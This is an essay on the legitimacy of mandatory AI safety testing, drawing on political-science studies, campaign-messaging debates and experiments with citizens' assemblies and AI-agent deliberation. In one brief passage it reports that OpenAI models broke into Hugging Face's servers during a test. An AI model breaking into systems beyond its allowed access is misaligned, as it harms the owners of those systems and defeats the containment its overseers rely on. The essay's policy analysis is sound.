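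Scharpf argues that legitimacy in modern democracies comes from people's say over decisions (input) and from policies that solve common problems (output). Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds the quality of the process in between, which includes accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. The table applies these ideas to mandatory testing before release.

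| Source of legitimacy | What it could mean for mandatory testing |
|---|---|
| People had a say | Elected legislators pass the rule, and the public helps decide which dangers testers look for |
| The process is fair | Testers have no stake in the result, treat all companies alike and publish their reasons |
| The rule works | Tests find dangerous faults without holding back safe systems for long |

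Scharpf thinks that success in one respect can't fully make up for failure in another. He also argues that a policy needs more legitimacy the more it interferes with things people care about. For decades, few people questioned the European Union's right to make rules, partly because most rules removed trade barriers and did not violate interests voters felt strongly about. This changed as the EU moved into more sensitive subjects, such as employment and security. Similarly, people may accept a two-week test of an unfamiliar system without much thought, but a worldwide halt would need much stronger justification.

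### Accepting decisions one dislikes

Tyler's *Governing amid Diversity* tested whether a fair process makes people more accepting of decisions they oppose. In two telephone experiments, each with 502 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, participants heard about an imaginary congressional committee. One committee considered federal aid for hospitals that perform abortions, and the other considered job training for Black Americans. Tyler randomly varied whether the committee's members represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether it held open hearings or met behind closed doors, and what it recommended. Participants then said whether they would vote for a member of Congress who supported the recommendation.

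The table shows how much of the variation in their answers each factor explained, calculated from Tyler's published results.

| Factor | Abortion | Job training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the participant agreed with the recommendation | 14.7% | 9.5% |
| Whether the committee represented all points of view | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Whether it held open hearings | 1.7% | 2.7% |

Fair procedure helped, with no clear sign that it helped less among people who disagreed with the outcome. But agreement with the outcome mattered two to five times as much as both procedural features combined. A campaign that fails to persuade people about testing therefore can't count on open hearings to make the rule legitimate.

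Fair procedure may matter more for obedience than for votes. In a survey of the second experiment's participants, those who thought Congress made decisions honestly and even-handedly felt a stronger obligation to obey federal law. Whether they thought its decisions favoured people like them made little difference. The survey can't establish causation, since people who already respect Congress may also judge its procedures more favourably.

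Age, gender, race, income and education had a significant effect in only 3 of 30 tests across the two experiments, so different groups judged the same procedures about equally fair. If this holds for AI, a campaign could promise everyone the same fair process, whichever message it uses to win support.

Repeated defeats may wear down this goodwill. In *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, researchers randomly assigned 2,146 people in Ireland to win or lose three imaginary referendums. With each additional loss, participants became less willing to accept the decision and considered the process less legitimate. After three losses, they also considered the political system less legitimate. People who have lost a fight over a local data centre and seen Congress override their state's AI law might therefore be less willing to accept a federal testing rule they consider too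 weak.

### What could erode acceptance

The drawbacks of testing are easier to see than the benefits. When a test delays a popular product, the company can blame the testers, but nobody can point to an accident that the test prevented. Testers could make the benefits more visible by publishing the faults they find once companies have fixed them.

A regulator can also fail, for example by approving a dangerous system or favouring one company, so it matters who does the testing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, tests run by companies were more popular than tests run by government experts, but people may not believe the companies' results. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, in which 57% had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, 42% in the Swiss authorities and 10% in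 technology companies. Only about a tenth of those invited answered, and Americans may feel differently, but the gap suggests that the most popular testers aren't necessarily the ones who would keep a rule credible.

A change of government could also undermine the legitimacy of safety rules, particularly in the United States, where trust in federal regulation of AI depends on which party is in power. Legislators can make a testing agency independent, but Scharpf notes that a later majority can usually revoke this independence with an ordinary law. A board with members from both parties and a right of appeal might reassure whichever side is out of power. But these safeguards would also make it harder for a government to act, because more people could block a decision. For example, an appeal process that protects companies from biased officials could also delay action against a dangerous system.

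Finally, tests will miss some dangerous systems. Even if testers catch nine in ten, the public will hear far more about the tenth. Campaigners who promised to prevent AI disasters will then appear to have been wrong, but they can still defend the rule if they only promised to make disasters less likely.

Campaigners should be especially careful with the story of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers. The break-in happened during a test, so a rule requiring tests before release might not have prevented it and could even lead to more such tests. The story better supports rules on how companies contain their models during development.

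No published study seems to have measured support for an AI testing rule before and after it took effect. Researchers could do something similar in Illinois, which in July 2026 adopted the first American law requiring annual independent audits of leading AI developers. They could survey 1,000 people there and 1,000 in a neighbouring state before the first audits, then survey the same people a year later. If earlier answers predicted later ones as well as they did in Annenberg's survey, the margin of error on the difference between the two states' changes in support would be just under four points.

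### Whether it is honest to start with familiar harms

Acceptance may also depend on how campaigners won the rule. Trippenbach and colleagues want to start with concerns about jobs and children, partly because they hope the resulting rules will also reduce catastrophic risks. Some campaigners consider this ordinary politics, in which people with different worries support the same law.

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, says that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in the same article that job losses, surveillance and harm to children are symptoms of one problem, the unaccountable power of AI investors and executives. If McCoy is right, a campaign about children addresses that underlying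 problem and so isn't a disguise for something else.

Others think this approach misleads people. Leahy and Gabe, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, want people who believe the world should stop developing human-level AI to say so publicly and unequivocally. They concede that public honesty can create opponents and reduce influence. *AI pause governance advocacy might be net-negative* raises the practical objection that regulation won without explaining the risk of extinction may not prevent extinction. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a broad movement would drop extinction from its demands, and that a badly run one would damage experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation.

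These objections are strongest when the rule doesn't address the harm the message describes. Suppose a parent supports mandatory testing because of a story about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. If the law requires testers to check for this as well as for loss of control, the parent gets what the campaign promised, even if its leaders cared more about something else. If the law covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, the parent has good reason to feel used. A campaign that uses fear of unemployment to win support for safety tests is harder to justify, since the tests wouldn't protect anyone's job.

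Campaigners can avoid much of the problem by giving both reasons. They could say that they want tests to protect children now and that they also fear losing control of later systems. Adding the second reason may not weaken the first, since Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that people worried about present harms and those worried about extinction support many of the same policies, so they could campaign together without hiding their different reasons. But the paper also reports complaints that extinction has "hijacked" the conversation, and people who feel that way may be reluctant to join.

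### Different audiences and exaggeration

A campaign can emphasize children to parents and national security to conservatives without misleading anyone. It can also describe specific rules to conservatives, who preferred them to "more regulation" in Engagious's dial tests, as long as it doesn't deny that the rules are regulation. It becomes dishonest when its promises conflict, for example if it tells some voters that testing will help America beat China and others that testing will slow the race down. To check its honesty, a campaign can ask whether it would be willing to publish all its messages on one page.

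Critics can use published message tests to discredit campaigners. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a British study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI. The letter tells readers to expect a flood of messages about warfare and the environment, because these tested better than messages about extinction. It doesn't show whether this kind of criticism changes anyone's mind.

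An experiment could measure how support for a safety rule changes when people learn about a campaign's other motives. Everyone would read the same message about children and chatbots, then the same description of a testing rule. One group would learn at the start that the campaign's leaders also fear extinction, another would learn it afterwards from a critical news article, and a third wouldn't be told. With about 1,500 people per group, researchers could detect a five-point difference in support. If support fell only in the group that read the critical article, campaigners would have a practical reason as well as a moral one to be open from the start.

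Exaggeration carries a similar risk. One of Blue Rose's scripts predicted that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a claim anyone can check when the time is up. *AI pause governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that people who overstate threats without expertise lose credibility on real ones. It adds that presenting AI's capabilities as a threat could encourage governments to race for them. Inflammatory language can also drive away a campaign's allies. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

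Playing down a danger can also damage trust. After a serious incident, people will find it hard to believe a company that called its system safe because it had passed a test, or a campaigner who privately expected extinction but talked only of "responsible innovation".

### What deliberation changes

Campaigners can also let the public help write the rules. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls can only partly settle what kind of regulation people want and who should make it.

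According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the organizers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of citizens, then survey them again after they have studied balanced materials, discussed the issue in small groups and questioned competing experts. Average opinions often change substantially, and the parties can move closer together on complex policies, though less so on symbolic issues tied to people's identities. Safety testing seems more like a complex policy than a symbolic issue, at least for now.

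Evidence on AI itself is limited but points the same way. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports some substantial, statistically significant changes of opinion after Meta held a forum on AI in several countries. Participants in every country rated the event at least eight out of ten.

In the Swiss project, the organizers invited 7,000 randomly chosen people to answer the survey and volunteer for an assembly. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organizers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery. The 40 met over two weekends in November 2025. They made 20 proposals, including one for a federal AI office, and called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

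Volunteers were less often right-wing than the survey's respondents (7% compared with 11% at the right end of the scale), and the lottery only partly corrected this. A critic could also object that fewer than 3% of those invited were willing to take part. The survey took place before the assembly, so it can't show whether the wider public accepts the proposals. This matters because the public sees only the result, without the four days the 40 participants had to learn and argue.

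Participation may help people accept a decision without changing their opinion of it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied people whose preferred policy had lost. It varied whether an AI system interviewed them and whether they saw a visualization of other people's views and experiences. Those who saw the visualization understood other people's perspectives better and reported small shifts in their own views. But their support for the policy, measured before and after, did not change, which is another reason to distrust people's own reports of having changed their minds.

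### Public input on a larger scale

Assemblies are slow and small, so some researchers want AI agents to speak for people in many discussions at once. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities three times, using a different method and topic each time. The table shows how satisfied they were with each method and, where reported, how far their own preferred budget moved.

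| Process | Satisfaction out of 10 | Average change in own budget |
|---|---|---|
| The participant joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 | 15.4 points |
| An AI agent interviews the participant and then speaks for them | 6.9 | 13.9 points |
| A single AI system interviews the participant and writes the policy | 6.1 | Not reported |

Participants considered the first two processes about equally fair, and both fairer than the third. The changes in their budgets are harder to interpret, because people who divide up 100 points twice will rarely give the same answer. Without a group that answered twice with no discussion in between, we can't tell how much of the 15-point change the discussion caused. Participants also didn't talk to other people, so we can learn little from the experiment about an ordinary citizens' assembly.

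The method also has a fairness problem that its users may not notice. In a separate experiment with simulated people, agents instructed to write more or cooperate less had more influence over the budget. Eighty percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system in this way. Anthis and colleagues are also affiliated with Google DeepMind, which a testing rule would regulate. If a company ran such a process to help write its own rules, people who disliked the result could reasonably question whether the process was neutral.

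Replacing citizens entirely with AI agents would be even riskier. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used AI agents to imitate participants in a real 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who chose a side, 57% wanted to resume at the start and 59% at the end. In the simulated panels, support ranged from 29% to 89% before the debate and from 31% to 49% after it. Every simulated panel ended with a majority against, so a government that relied on them would have received the opposite advice.

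Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, calls for citizens' assemblies to inform global decisions as well as local ones. To learn whether an assembly's involvement makes a testing rule more legitimate, researchers could describe the same rule to everyone but randomly vary whether they say a citizens' assembly, elected legislators or AI companies drafted it. They should then ask the rule's opponents whether companies ought to obey it anyway. If more opponents said yes when told that an assembly had drafted it, the assembly's involvement would have made the rule more legitimate, even if support for the rule hadn't risen.
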